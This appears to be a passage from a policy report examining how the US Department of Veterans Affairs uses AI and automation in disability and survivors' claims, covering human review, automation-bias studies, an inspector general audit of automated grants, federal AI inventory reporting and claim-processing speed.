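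Peltier's more modest example of AI already in use at SSA is an internal chatbot that answers employees' policy questions and links to the relevant documents. Employees can check its answers before acting on them, and it doesn't change claimants' files. Its success is good evidence for linking outputs to sources, but provides little evidence about how safely an agent could open or alter claims.

Nondeterminism also makes an action harder to review. Where full records are impractical, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest rerunning a contested decision under observation. A fixed rule gives the same result when it is rerun on the same inputs. An agent may take a different route the second time and get the date right, leaving the veteran with no explanation of the original error. An agency that uses agents therefore has to record every tool call, with its inputs and result, as it happens.

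## Does human review catch the software's errors?

Records of an agent's steps help only if somebody reads them, and most of the other controls also need an official to compare the software's output with the source page. VA's public defence of its tools also relies on human review. At a House hearing in July 2026, Robert Orifici said that a trained VA employee, not AI or automation, decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. His statement does not cover the automatic grants to survivors.

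Human review is a reasonable defence against the software's errors. About 80% of VBA's 600,000 pending claims were at the evidence-gathering stage, so software that collects evidence speeds up the slow part and leaves the judgement to someone who knows the rating rules. Sandra Flint, who oversees VBA's field operations, told a House committee in April that a specialist can find a record the software misses, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. A person may also recognise an unusual case the engineers didn't plan for.

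Using AI in government also affects how much control people feel they have. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the UK read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail work, done either by officials or with AI. Perceived loss of control averaged 4.14 on a seven-point scale when officials did the work, about 4.5 when the description stressed AI's benefits, and about 5.4 when it also mentioned a drawback, such as decisions that are hard to challenge. The experiment measured perceptions, so it can't show whether officials catch errors, and it didn't test whether people feel more in control when an official checks the AI's work.

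### The blood pressure summaries

The most detailed test of VA's argument is several years old. In December 2021, VBA's Boise office began using software on claims from veterans who already had a rating for hypertension (high blood pressure) and wanted a higher one. VBA chose hypertension because its rating criteria are objective. The software pulled blood pressure readings and medications from the veterans' medical records and listed them on a summary sheet for the rating specialist.

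*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (VA OIG, 2023) sampled 60 of the 183 claims that VBA had completed this way by September 2022. Inspectors found deficient sheets in 11 of 30 claims from the first six months (37%) and 17 of 30 from the next four (57%). VBA had encouraged them to review the later claims because it had revised the search software. With samples this small, the increase could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the revision helped.

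Some of the errors were easy to spot. One sheet listed a reading from 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959, and presented oxygen levels as blood pressure. Another sheet showed only two of a veteran's three readings from one day. One of the two was high enough for a higher rating, and the specialist, who apparently used only those two, granted the increase. The third reading was in the treatment records and would have changed the decision, but nothing on the sheet showed that it was missing.

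Staff still had to search the files themselves because the software couldn't search the viewer that combines records from VA, the Defense Department and private clinics. Each sheet carried a warning to check other sources by hand. Specialists told the inspectors that the sheet was less helpful than they had expected because they had to verify it, but also that they might rely on it alone despite the warning. VA's lawyers saw little legal risk in deciding a claim on a single reading, because specialists must review all the evidence whatever the sheet contains. That safeguard depended on specialists doing the work the sheet was meant to save them.

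The inspectors also found that 16 of the 60 decisions (27%) were wrong, but they mainly blamed unclear guidance. An email had told the Boise staff that one blood pressure reading could be enough, whereas VBA's manual calls for three at an examination. VBA's national reviewers later checked 35 automated cases that specialists had rated on a single reading, and 27 needed correction. VBA denied any direct link between the tool and the accuracy of decisions. The case of the missing reading seems to contradict that, but the 27% doesn't measure how often specialists trusted a sheet with errors.

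VBA's own quality reviewers, who were assigned to check the summary sheets, provide better evidence about human checking. They examined 167 of the 183 claims and reported that the sheets were 100% accurate, even where the inspectors had found deficiencies. A contractor then examined 37 sheets and found errors on every one. The contractor may have applied a stricter standard, but that can't explain why the reviewers found no errors at all. A VBA leader suggested that the reviewers weren't the right people for the job because they had no expertise in automation.

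The 2022 error rates shouldn't be applied to today's software. VBA replaced the internal reviewers with the contractor, adopted a staged testing plan, and agreed in January 2023 that the software must look for three readings. VA officials said in April 2026 that they update the tool every six to eight weeks. VA's press office told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that VA had made multiple improvements and that the inspector general had signed off on its progress in December 2025. But Jason Anderson, a rating specialist who left VA in May 2025, called the tool "really hit or miss." He said that it let him process more claims, but that he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error.

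### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Most experiments test wrong advice, which is easier to set up.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment to benefits work. In it, 125 caseworkers took a 45-question test on food stamp rules. The caseworkers came from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply, so they don't decide claims themselves. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question, and the researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

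Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions scored on average about 21 percentage points higher than the control group, which got 49% of questions right. To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions on which the chatbot was sometimes wrong. Without a suggestion, caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, where they cut it by about two-thirds.

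On those figures, a chatbot that was right only a little more than a third of the time would still improve the average score on these questions. An agency that tracks only its average could therefore miss errors its staff would not have made alone. The caseworkers also couldn't judge how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship.

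This experiment probably overstates the problem for VA, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a rating specialist can open the file. VA's current summaries also don't recommend an answer. VA planned a tool called Smart Ratings Recommendation that would propose a rating for a specialist to approve, but VA told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely.

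How often people follow wrong advice depends on who they are and what they are doing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts doing work that suited their jobs. These results are encouraging for an agency with experienced staff, although VBA's quality reviewers were experienced too.

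The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

The direction of the error may matter as well. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective mark if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If benefits staff behave the same way, they will be worst at correcting the errors that cost claimants money. One experiment on marking isn't enough to show that they do, but an agency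 could easily test it.

### When people improve on the software

The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial (sample size 4,681) in which some staff could see an algorithm's predictions while deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Staff shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not simply follow the predictions. Simulations suggested that staff and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

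People don't always defer to software. Eiermann and Fitzpatrick found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a risk score, partly because the score took no account of context. This protects families from wrong scores, but it also means that accurate scores do little to improve decisions. In a field experiment at public employment agencies, described in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) found that predictions of how long people would stay unemployed changed how caseworkers spent their effort, but not in the way the agencies intended.

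Child protection staff can improve on a score because they know things about a family that the score leaves out. A VA rating specialist has the training, and usually the motivation, to correct the software, but much of what the specialist knows about a new claim comes from the record the software created.

### Errors the reviewer never sees

A wrong recommendation is easier for a reviewer to catch than an omission, because the reviewer can see it and disagree. If software suggests a 10% rating for a badly damaged knee, a specialist who has read the medical report will probably object. But if the software leaves tinnitus off the list of claimed conditions, the evidence search, examination order and summary all follow that list and omit it too. To a busy reviewer, their agreement looks like a sign that the claim is in order.

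VA's interface may strengthen that impression. Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, told the House in April that the decision-support tool shows staff that "this piece has been satisfied" for each requirement it has checked. This helps staff review the listed requirements, but it can't alert them to a condition missing from the list.

Staff can go and find missing information, as Flint points out, but they first have to suspect that something is missing. The hypertension specialist could have opened the treatment records and found the third reading, but had no obvious reason to look because the sheet already showed two plausible readings.

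An agency should worry less about how alert its reviewers are than about whether they open the original application. In a hypothetical example, the software omits a condition in 20 of every 1,000 claims. Specialists open the original application for 30% of claims and notice 90% of the omissions in those claims, so they catch about five of the 20. Training them to notice every omission in the applications they open would raise that to six, while having them open every application and read no more carefully than before would raise it to 18.

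### A reviewer's day

Whether they look depends partly on time. Suppose a rating specialist has seven working hours a day after breaks and meetings, and decides four claims. That allows 105 minutes for each. According to The War Horse, the evidence in a claim can run to hundreds or sometimes thousands of pages. At ten seconds a page, which is skimming, the day looks like this:

| Pages in the file | Time to skim every page | What remains of the 105 minutes |
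|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33 minutes | 72 minutes to weigh the evidence and write the decision |
| 600 | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1,500 | 250 minutes | Nothing, since the skimming alone takes more than two claims' worth of time |

Nobody can keep reading every file in full for long, so a summary is very useful. If it directs the specialist to the 40 most relevant pages of a 600-page file, reading them at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes. But the specialist then never sees the other 560 pages, and a legal duty to review all the evidence doesn't give them more time to read.

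Checking the claim record takes far less time than rereading a medical history. Comparing the date and the list of conditions with the application form might take three minutes per claim, or 12 minutes a day for four claims. A reviewer who reasonably lacks time to reread the history should therefore still have time to check the form.

Staff cuts make every check harder. If an office loses one specialist in five and the workload stays the same, each remaining specialist must decide five claims a day instead of four, and the time for each falls from 105 minutes to 84. At the July hearing, Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, put the cuts at 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. VA had also raised mandatory overtime that year from 20 to 25 hours a month, according to The War Horse. Anderson worked his overtime on Saturday and Sunday mornings, when a missing line on a form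 is probably harder to catch.

Budzinski also said that VA punishes employees for missing production standards while giving them unreliable tools, and that examiners had come to feel like an "unpaid software tester". Her complaint matches what AFGE told the same subcommittee about wrongly extracted conditions. She has political reasons to criticise VA, but the incentive she describes is real. If correcting the software earns no credit towards a production target, examiners who check carefully will appear less productive.

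The people who are supposed to catch errors on appeal also face production pressure. VA now expects its top lawyers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals to draft four decisions a week instead of three. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time for each from more than 13 hours to 10. VA said the change reflects the abilities of its most experienced lawyers. Kate Kovarovic, a lawyer who left the Board in January 2026 partly because of the higher requirement, said exhausted colleagues would miss things.

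VA's Devlin told the House that greater use of AI had not led to more errors and that accuracy had passed 94% by the end of March, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that the 94% figure counts individual issues, and that VA got only 83.31% of whole claims right. The two figures are consistent. If a claim has three issues and VA gets each right 94% of the time, it gets all three right about 83% of the time. Flint defended counting by issue, saying that it shows where the problems are, while a single mistake makes a whole claim count as wrong.

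Counting errors by issue is reasonable for most purposes, but it could miss omissions at claim creation. If reviewers score only the issues that VA decided, a veteran's claim for tinnitus, a knee condition and a back condition could be scored as fully correct even if the tinnitus was left out when the claim was created. Neither figure separates the software's errors from the staff's.

### Ways to make review work

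A *blind second review* gives the application to another person without showing them the software's output. The War Horse reports that a VA quality specialist now checks three to five random claims from each rater a month, or about 4% to 6% of the claims for a rater who decides 80 a month. This check, like the second signature on an award, isn't independent if it starts from the same claim record.

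In a blind version, the second person would type the date and conditions from the scanned form without seeing the software's output, and the system would flag any differences. If the software and the person each missed 2% of conditions independently, both would miss four conditions in 10,000. The real figure would be higher, because bad handwriting is hard for both to read. Even so, this is the strongest check for omissions, and an agency could afford it for at least a sample of claims.

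*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows why blind review matters, since it can lead to a different conclusion than asking staff what they think. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado drafted follow-up questions for old cases, sometimes with AI help and sometimes without. All eight called the AI useful. But when the state's quality staff compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them, they saw no clear improvement from AI help. The average drafting time fell by a negligible four seconds.

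An agency can use *seeded errors* to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Staff copy old claims, change a date or delete a condition, and mix the copies into the normal work. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also report 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 50, and 20 got through. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so staff should model them on past mistakes. The system also has to block any action on the copies, or a real veteran could get a letter about a fake claim. Examiners who already feel like software testers may resent the exercise, and if the agency used the results to discipline them, they would probably raise hasty false alarms instead of checking more carefully.

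Showing the source page makes checking easier. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can verify an answer. They note that earlier work found citations increase trust, and they are still studying whether citations improve accuracy. A link makes things worse if people trust the answer more because of it but don't open it. Links also don't help with omissions, since a missing entry has no link. To help with omissions, the screen could highlight any filled-in line on the form that the software didn't use. Adding a missing condition should take one click, because people make fewer corrections when correcting takes more effort. A warning helps less, as the hypertension sheets showed.

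*Protected time* gives reviewers a fixed period for checking that doesn't count against their production. The Colorado trial offers some support for it. Quality staff compared 105 pairs of questionnaires. Each pair had one that an official wrote without AI during the trial and one that the agency had originally sent. The staff preferred the trial version 56% of the time and the original 26%. This may be because officials in the trial had no backlog, but they may also have been more skilled than average or taken more care because researchers were watching.

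Protected time for checking the claim record would require few staff. Three minutes on each of the 3.11 million disability claims that VA processed in fiscal year 2026 comes to about 155,000 hours, or the work of about 86 full-time employees at 1,800 hours a year. That is about 3% of the 2,700 examiners Budzinski said VA had lost.

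## How are the limits audited, and what have audits found?

A reviewer who sees one claim at a time can easily mistake a fault that affects every claim for normal practice. An audit can find such a fault because someone outside the daily work checks a sample of finished claims against the evidence and the law. VA OIG did this for VBA's automatic grants to survivors and published the results on 30 April 2026.

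### Grants with no human involvement

The benefit is Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly tax-free payment to the survivors of a veteran whose death resulted from military service. VBA's software scans documents such as the application and the death certificate, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and produces the notification letter. Some claims therefore go from creation to notification with no human involvement.

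A claim that fails a rule at any stage goes to staff in Philadelphia, where the employee who enters an award may not also authorise it. The automated route does not separate entering an award from authorising it.

The inspectors looked at grants from September 2023 to August 2024, about 8,100 decisions after excluding cases outside the review's scope. They drew two samples of 80. One was from cases in which hypertension had caused or contributed to the death, because early testing had suggested more errors there, and the other was from all other causes of death.

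The available evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency.

| What was wrong | Decisions in the sample of 160 | Estimate for the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| The decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| The decision lacked the long explanation that the manual then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
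| The letter did not describe the evidence as required | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| The letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| An internal summary sheet had its entries in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| The payment was wrong | 9 | At least 190 |

These faults differ greatly in seriousness. The order of entries on an internal sheet doesn't affect a survivor who is already receiving the money. Staff often skipped the long explanation too.

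The poor evidence lists matter more. Most decisions listed only the death certificate and left out, for example, the evidence that the claimant was the surviving spouse. Letters typically mentioned "The application" without the date VA received it. If the software recorded that date wrongly, a widow couldn't tell from the letter why her payments had started late.

The missing favourable findings can also hurt survivors later, because those who file another claim may not know that VA is bound by a finding it has already made.

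The audit doesn't show whether the software does worse than people, because VA OIG had no matching sample of manual decisions. The habit of skipping the long explanation suggests that some of the same faults would have turned up in manual decisions too.

It also covers only survivors' claims, so it doesn't by itself refute VA's statement that a trained employee decides every disability claim. It doesn't cover another set of end-to-end grants either. VBA told the inspectors it had been making those since 2014, under a separate provision for survivors of certain severely disabled veterans.

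### How many payments were wrong?

Nine of the 160 decisions led to a wrong payment. The software sometimes set the wrong start date, left out caregiver payments, granted the benefit for a condition unrelated to service, or failed to verify that the claimant was eligible.

VA OIG estimated that 418 of the 8,100 decisions, or about 5%, had payment errors, worth $6.7 million in total. This differs from the sample's rate of 5.6% (nine in 160) because the inspectors drew equal samples from groups of different sizes, about 1,000 hypertension cases and about 7,500 others. After an adjustment for cases outside the review's scope, each sampled hypertension decision represents about 12 decisions and each of the others about 90.

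The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained so few errors. One more error among the non-hypertension cases would have raised it by about 90 decisions, and VA OIG's 90% confidence interval runs from 124 to 713 decisions. The inspectors therefore published a lower limit. The widely quoted figures of "at least 2%" and "at least $2.7 million" come from that limit, so 2% is the minimum error rate.

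A minimum is a sensible figure for criticising an agency because it is hard to dispute. The central estimate is more useful for planning repairs. It implies about 420 wrong payments averaging $16,000, some too high and some too low.

VBA objected that VA OIG hadn't explained how it determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error. VA OIG replied that it hadn't determined this and had sampled more of them only to test an early suspicion. The weights support VA OIG. Its report gives only the combined count of nine errors, but an estimate of 418 fits five errors among the hypertension cases and four among the others (5 × 12 + 4 × 90 = 420). If that split is right, the two groups had almost the same error rate in the samples.

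### The defect that VBA closed in a month

In April 2020, a VBA analyst reported in the agency's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA OIG concluded that the Pension and Fiduciary Service, the part of VBA that runs survivors' benefits, took no action. The service reasoned that survivors would see both documents listed, the application in the letter and the death certificate in the decision. The defect report was closed the same month.

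The reasoning made some sense, but it didn't account for any other document the software might have used, or for the manual's requirement to give form names and dates. The fault was still there in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors checked another 20 decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

The analyst's warning came early enough to fix the rule before it had produced thousands of letters, whichever start date is correct. VA OIG says this automation began in May 2020, which would mean that the analyst caught the problem before launch. VBA says it began in November 2019.

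VBA's later checks were unlikely to catch the problem. VBA reviewed automated decisions after system changes, when it noticed a trend, and through a regular quality programme. During the year that VA OIG examined, the first two kinds of review produced no recommendations for improving the automation. The regular programme used a checklist that covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome, but not whether the letter contained the favourable findings or the evidence list was complete. The checklist for manual claims did cover legal and procedural requirements, such as a complete summary of the evidence.

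VBA defended having two checklists by saying that manual reviews look for "human variance", which software that follows fixed rules does not have. This is partly right, because the software applies its rules the same way each time, so there is less reason to keep rechecking it for consistency. But a rule with a mistake in it repeats the mistake every time, as the evidence lists did in all 160 cases. That is a reason to check each version of the rules against every legal requirement before it goes live, and again after each change. The documents that the software reads also vary a great deal.

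### What Congress was not told

VA did not disclose the end-to-end grants to survivors in its modernisation plan of March 2023 or in the supplement it sent Congress in December 2024.

VBA had already asked VA's lawyers how the PACT Act affected these grants. On 3 August 2022, a week before the act became law, the lawyers said in an updated opinion that the act's automation principles were aspirational and would not stop VA from automatically paying certain survivors' benefits. In their view, VA only had to describe how it planned to incorporate the principles.

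That makes the omission harder to excuse. If VA only had to describe its approach, the description needed to include the process that most obviously departed from the principles. A member of Congress who read the plan could reasonably have believed that a person reviewed the software's work before every payment.

### VA's response and what remains open

VA OIG recommended consulting VA's lawyers about the plan sent to Congress. It also recommended that VBA strengthen and monitor the automation so that decisions and letters comply with the law and the manual, and that VBA revise its checklist so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as manual ones.

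VBA accepted the recommendation about the automation only in part. In its March 2026 response, it maintained that automated death decisions "comply with all legal requirements" and promised updates to meet procedural guidance. That response is in tension with the earlier views of its own Pension and Fiduciary Service staff, who had agreed with the inspectors about the evidence lists in March 2025 and about the favourable findings that May.

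VBA accepted the change to the checklist but said the two versions would never be identical. VA OIG answered that it hadn't asked for identical versions.

As of late August 2026, VA OIG listed the recommendation on the automation as open and the other two as closed and implemented, both on 8 July. Closing the checklist recommendation means VA OIG was satisfied with the revision, but doesn't show that the new checklist has caught anything yet. Closing the recommendation on legal advice also doesn't show that Congress has received a corrected plan, because VBA had to act only if the advice called for it.

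The open recommendation matters most to survivors. VBA planned to move to a new system, Smart Pension Automation, in April 2026 and then add dates of receipt, better explanations and updated favourable findings to the letters, with a target of 31 October 2026. The software that produced the faulty letters may therefore be replaced soon, but checking whether the faults remain will require a new sample from the new system.

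### Testing the limits directly

VA OIG's audit checked finished decisions against the rules for making them. To determine whether the three limits hold, an auditor would also have to test the system itself, ideally with invented claims in a copy of the live system.

| What to test | How to test it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Log in as the intake software and try to start a payment, change bank details and close a claim | Any attempt succeeds |
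| Logs | Give an auditor finished claims with their stored records, and ask what produced each date and condition | The auditor has to ask the engineers |
| Reversal | Take a claim with a wrong date as far as a draft award, then correct the date | Any later step still uses the wrong date |
| Notices | Compare letters with the original forms, and call some of the people who received them | People can't tell what the agency recorded or how to object |
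| Time to correction | Count the days from the error until the claimant has everything they were owed | Corrections arrive too late to undo the harm |

The permissions test needs a second part to catch indirect effects on payments. The auditor should change only the date of receipt on an invented claim and let the staff process it as usual. If the payment changes and nobody has opened the scanned page, the software has in effect taken a financial action.

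Agencies have to keep logs for as long as somebody might need them. A veteran can allege clear and unmistakable error decades after a decision. A system that deletes its records after two years will pass an audit this year, but the records will be gone when the veteran needs them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers how agencies should decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. An auditor should ask how the agency classified each of these for its intake software and how long it will keep them.

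In the reversal test, the auditor should wait several weeks before making the correction. Almost any system can reverse an action after five minutes. Reversal is harder after six weeks, when a clinic may have booked an appointment, a letter may have gone out and a second employee may have added evidence to the claim.

An agency can make its time to correction look short by choosing when to stop counting. The April 2020 defect took less than a month if the agency counts from the defect report to its closure, but survivors were still not getting a proper list of the evidence in November 2025, more than five and a half years later. An average can also mislead, because a quick correction for most people may hide a few who waited past the deadline for a full remedy, so an agency should publish its slowest cases as well as the typical one.

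### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor checks 80 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>80</sup>. At a rate of 3.7%, that chance is about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3.7%, but a rate of 2% or 3% remains quite possible. A larger sample narrows this down slowly:

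| Claims checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Errors this would mean among 8,100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 300 |
| 160 | 1.9% | 150 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 80 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 |

When a sample of claims contains no errors, dividing three by the number checked gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. The same calculation limits the share of sound decisions when every sampled decision fails. All 160 sampled decisions failed the evidence requirement, but VA OIG could conclude only that at least 7,969 of 8,119 did, so up to 150 may have been sound.

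Small samples are likely to miss rare errors, even those that do serious harm. If one claim in a thousand has the wrong date of receipt, a sample of 80 has only about an 8% chance of including one. Instead of sampling for this error, an agency can use a program to compare the date on every claim with the mail portal's record of when the packet arrived, and staff can review the mismatches. Sampling is better kept for questions that require someone to read a page, such as whether the software listed every condition.

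Even a very large sample will not reveal a defect that the checklist leaves out. VBA's old checklist for automated decisions did not cover missing favourable findings, so reviewers could have checked all 8,119 grants without recording any, and the result would have looked extremely precise.

Auditors can also miss errors in claim creation by sampling only finished decisions. That sample leaves out applications that never became claims, such as a veteran's packet that somebody marked unidentifiable. To catch these errors, auditors have to randomly sample incoming mail and check whether each packet led to a claim and whether the claim matches the form.

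### What agencies report about themselves

VA OIG worked on its audit from October 2024 to January 2026, and by the end the newest decisions in its main sample were more than a year old. The federal AI inventory is quicker and covers far more systems, but each agency describes its own systems.

The 2025 federal AI inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). VA reported 215 of the 445, the most of any agency. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also counts 445 high-impact uses. But Government Executive reports 56 agencies and growth of 105% since 2024, while Brookings reports 41 agencies and growth of 69%, so comparisons between years need some care.

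High-impact systems are supposed to have safeguards, and the inventory has fields for them. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 systems. Agencies reported that an appeal process was in progress for 78 more and did not apply to 34, and they left the field blank for the other 317. For each of the other safeguards, they left 317 or 318 entries blank and reported the safeguard as established for between 37 and 47 systems.

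The count of 16 is best treated as a single source's tally. AI Analytics built it from OMB's own file, but agencies answered in their own words, so AI Analytics had to sort the answers into categories. Brookings and Government Executive support the total of 445 but don't give a count of appeal processes. AI Analytics also writes in the tally's introduction that roughly seven in ten *agencies* were silent, but its table counts systems. OMB last changed the file on 14 April 2026, according to Government Executive, and AI Analytics got the same totals when it rebuilt its register on 20 August.

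### Why a blank does not mean that a safeguard is missing

Many of the blanks are allowed, because OMB requires these answers only for deployed systems. MeriTalk reported that VA's 367 entries comprise 138 deployed systems, 21 pilots, 136 systems not yet deployed and 72 retired ones. VA can therefore leave these fields blank for at least 77 of its 215 high-impact entries, even if all 138 deployed systems are high-impact.

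A blank also doesn't show that claimants lack appeal rights. A veteran can appeal a benefits decision whether or not VA has filled in a field about the software behind it. Conversely, an agency could truthfully report an established appeal process for its intake software because claimants can appeal decisions, even if no claimant ever learns what the software entered.

Still, the exemption for undeployed systems can't explain all the missing information. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact systems and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. Members of the public can't tell from the inventory whether the agencies have the safeguards and failed to report them, or don't have them.

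After the April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had done, and its article *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* listed VA among those that had fulfilled the requirements. This makes it more likely that VA's blanks reflect poor reporting, but it is not an outside check.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said that VA's 2024 inventory described how it managed risks to veterans, but the 2025 edition lacked that detail. She said VA might be taking the same care and choosing to publish less, but the lack of information gave her "a lot less confidence" (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

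### Systems that leave the category

Around the April deadline, some agencies decided that certain systems were no longer high-impact. FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from an AI records management system and the Department of Energy reclassified two deployed systems. These decisions may have been correct, since a records tool doesn't sound especially dangerous and careful officials would naturally review their labels before a deadline. But readers can't tell from the inventory whether an agency removed a label because it was wrong or because removing it was convenient.

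Across the government, 110 systems were presumed high-impact but found not to be. Brookings also matched entries between years and found that 32 systems labeled as affecting rights or safety in 2024 had lost the equivalent label in 2025, while eight had gained it. For more than half of the systems that lost the label, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

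Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called that definition "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, since AI often informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Claim-creation software would clearly meet that test, but so would many harmless tools, and agencies would have to document them all.

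### GAO's framework and its testimony

GAO audits agencies' use of AI with an accountability framework that it published in 2021, after a forum of experts and interviews with auditors, developers and civil liberties advocates. It groups good practice under four headings, which Thomas set out for Congress in July 2026. For claim creation, they could work like this:

- **Governance:** the agency sets up processes to manage and oversee the system. Someone should own each intake rule and have the authority to switch it off.
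- **Data:** the data are reliable and representative. Engineers should test the software on real mail, including bad handwriting and crooked scans.
- **Performance:** the results serve the programme's aims. For intake, this means that the record matches what the claimant sent.
- **Monitoring:** the system stays reliable and relevant over time. The agency should repeat its tests whenever a form, a law or the software changes.

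VBA's old checklist for survivors' claims dealt mainly with performance, narrowly defined as reaching the right outcome. The handling of the 2020 defect report was a failure of governance. Better data or a more accurate model would not have helped, because the people who could have changed the rule saw the issue and decided it wasn't a problem.

The framework is deliberately general and doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a deadline for agencies to correct a wrong date. GAO is updating it.

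Thomas's testimony drew on GAO's earlier reports, VA's public documents and VA OIG's reviews, including the one on survivors' claims, rather than on new tests of VA's claims software. He told Congress that almost all of the automated decisions and letters on survivors' claims had legal or procedural problems, but this repeated VA OIG's finding and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

GAO has made 43 recommendations on VA's disability compensation programme since 2021, and VA had fully implemented 28 of them by July 2026. Thomas also warned that generative AI can make it hard to identify who is accountable for a decision, which could complicate a veteran's appeal.

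Thomas was more positive about the inventory than Brookings or Friedler. In December 2023, GAO had recommended that fifteen agencies correct their AI inventories, and Thomas told Congress that VA had done so by including all the required information in its 2025 edition. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because GAO was judging VA against a recommendation made more than a year before OMB created the high-impact category. The "required information" may therefore not have included the newer safeguard fields.

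The most useful precedent in the testimony is VBMS, the case system. When VA began building VBMS in 2009, it set no goals for response time or user satisfaction. VA surveyed users in 2017 but did not ensure that the results were statistically valid, and it still set no goals for satisfaction. Without such goals, nobody could say whether the system had met expectations. An audit of claim-creation software would have the same problem unless VA first decided how many missed conditions it would tolerate and how soon a veteran should get a wrong date corrected.

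## How much speed do the safeguards cost?

VA set no goals for user satisfaction when it built its case system, but it has a goal for speed. In April 2026, VA Secretary Doug Collins said the department was working towards "30 to 40 days for every claim", according to The War Horse. Having a person check before the software acts can take up some of that time. How much checking an agency can justify depends on which steps take the most time and how much an uncaught error would harm the claimant.

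### How much faster VA has become

VA officials told Congress in April 2026 that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81. The longer series below combines that testimony with published figures from VA, the American Legion (2026) and Keller, and with figures from *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, Gallucci's statement to Congress for the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW).

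| Period | Average days to complete a claim |
|---|---|
| End of fiscal year 2013 | 378 |
| August 2024 | 151.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | 141.5 |
| April 2026 hearing | 81 |
| End of May 2026 | 78.6 |
| October 2026 | 69.2 |

The average was already falling by about two days a month before January 2025. It then fell by about four days a month until the April hearing. In November 2026, VA announced a total cut of 46%. October's average implies a cut of 51%, probably because VA's figure uses an average over a longer period.

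VA counts a claim as backlogged once it has been pending for more than 125 days. According to Gallucci, the backlog peaked at about 400,000 claims in January 2024. *Faster, Better, or Both?* (2026), the Nimitz Group's summary of the April hearing, reports a fall from over 264,000 to about 83,000. Watkins (2026), in *Veterans get one day of thanks — and VA red tape year-round*, reports that the backlog dropped below 70,000 in July and was back up to 79,004 on 31 October. VA received more than 3.15 million claims in fiscal year 2026 and processed about 3.11 million, so some growth in the backlog isn't surprising.

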